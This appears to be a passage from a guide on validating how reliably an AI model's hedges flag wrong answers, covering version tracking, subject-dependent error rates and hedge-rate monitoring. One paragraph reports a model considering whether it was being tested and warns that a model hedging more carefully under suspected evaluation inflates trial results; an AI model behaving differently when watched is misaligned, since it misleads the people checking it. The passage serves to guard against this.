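A validation result applies only to the model, prompt and kind of question tested. A new model needs a new trial, because models differ widely in how many of their errors they state without hedging. Some services also update a model without changing its name, so the log should include the exact version whenever the service provides it. Ding could not determine which versions of GPT-4.1 the students had used, and had to repeat part of the study with a dated version to check the main pattern.

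A new prompt can change the doubt expressed in a model's answers even if the model stays the same. An instruction to sound friendlier, for example, might add hedges to correct answers or remove them from questionable ones. The editors should repeat the trial after any change to the request for doubt or to the instructions about tone.

The chance that a hedged or unhedged answer is wrong can change with the subject. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. If the models hedged the same share of wrong answers in both groups, and the same share of right answers, an unhedged answer would have about a 30% chance of being wrong on a general question and a 53% chance on a specialist one. A publisher that validates an assistant on museum opening hours should therefore test it again before using it for advice on visas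 or altitude sickness.

Between trials, the editors can track how often the assistant hedges, which requires no answer key. In the example, about 15% of answers contain a hedge, or 30 in every 200. If the count jumps to 60, the model, the prompt or the mix of questions has probably changed, and the editors should run a new trial. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the assistant could have started hedging on right answers instead of wrong ones without changing the total.

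Validation can also fail if the model recognises the trial as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Questions about bus times may look less like a test, but a long batch of trivia with no other context could still look like one. If the model hedges more carefully when it suspects a test, its hedges will look more reliable in the trial than they are in daily use.

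The best protection is to validate on answers from ordinary work, chosen at random only after the model has written them. The editors can plant errors at the same stage, so the reviewers will see them but the model won't.
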